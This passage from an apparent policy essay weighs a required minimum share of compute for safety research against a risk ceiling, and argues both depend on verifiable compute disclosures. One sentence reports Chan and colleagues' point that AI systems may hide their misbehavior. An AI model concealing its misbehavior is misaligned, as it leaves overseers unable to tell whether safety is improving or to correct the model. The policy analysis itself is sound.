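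Even research progress may not make the company's models safer. The researchers might solve a problem that turns out not to matter, or develop a method the company never uses because it would slow its products down. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems may hide their misbehavior, which makes it hard to tell whether safety is improving.

A minimum share still has two advantages over a ceiling. It doesn't require agreement on the size of the danger, and it supports research that may take years to produce results. A company under a ceiling alone could neglect that research as long as its current models seemed safe enough. Among the constant shares that Gan tested, little is lost by committing to one before anyone knows how productive safety research will be, unless that research also advances capability. The two rules could work together, with a modest minimum to support long-term research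 and a ceiling to control the risk from models already in use.

A minimum share and a risk ceiling would both require reliable information about compute. If a company exceeded a risk ceiling, the regulator might order it to stop training its next model, and would then have to confirm that none of the company's chips were still training it. Lifland argues that nearly every proposal for slowing AI development depends on this kind of verification, including those that don't mention compute. Governments could therefore start with audited disclosures and choose between the two rules later.
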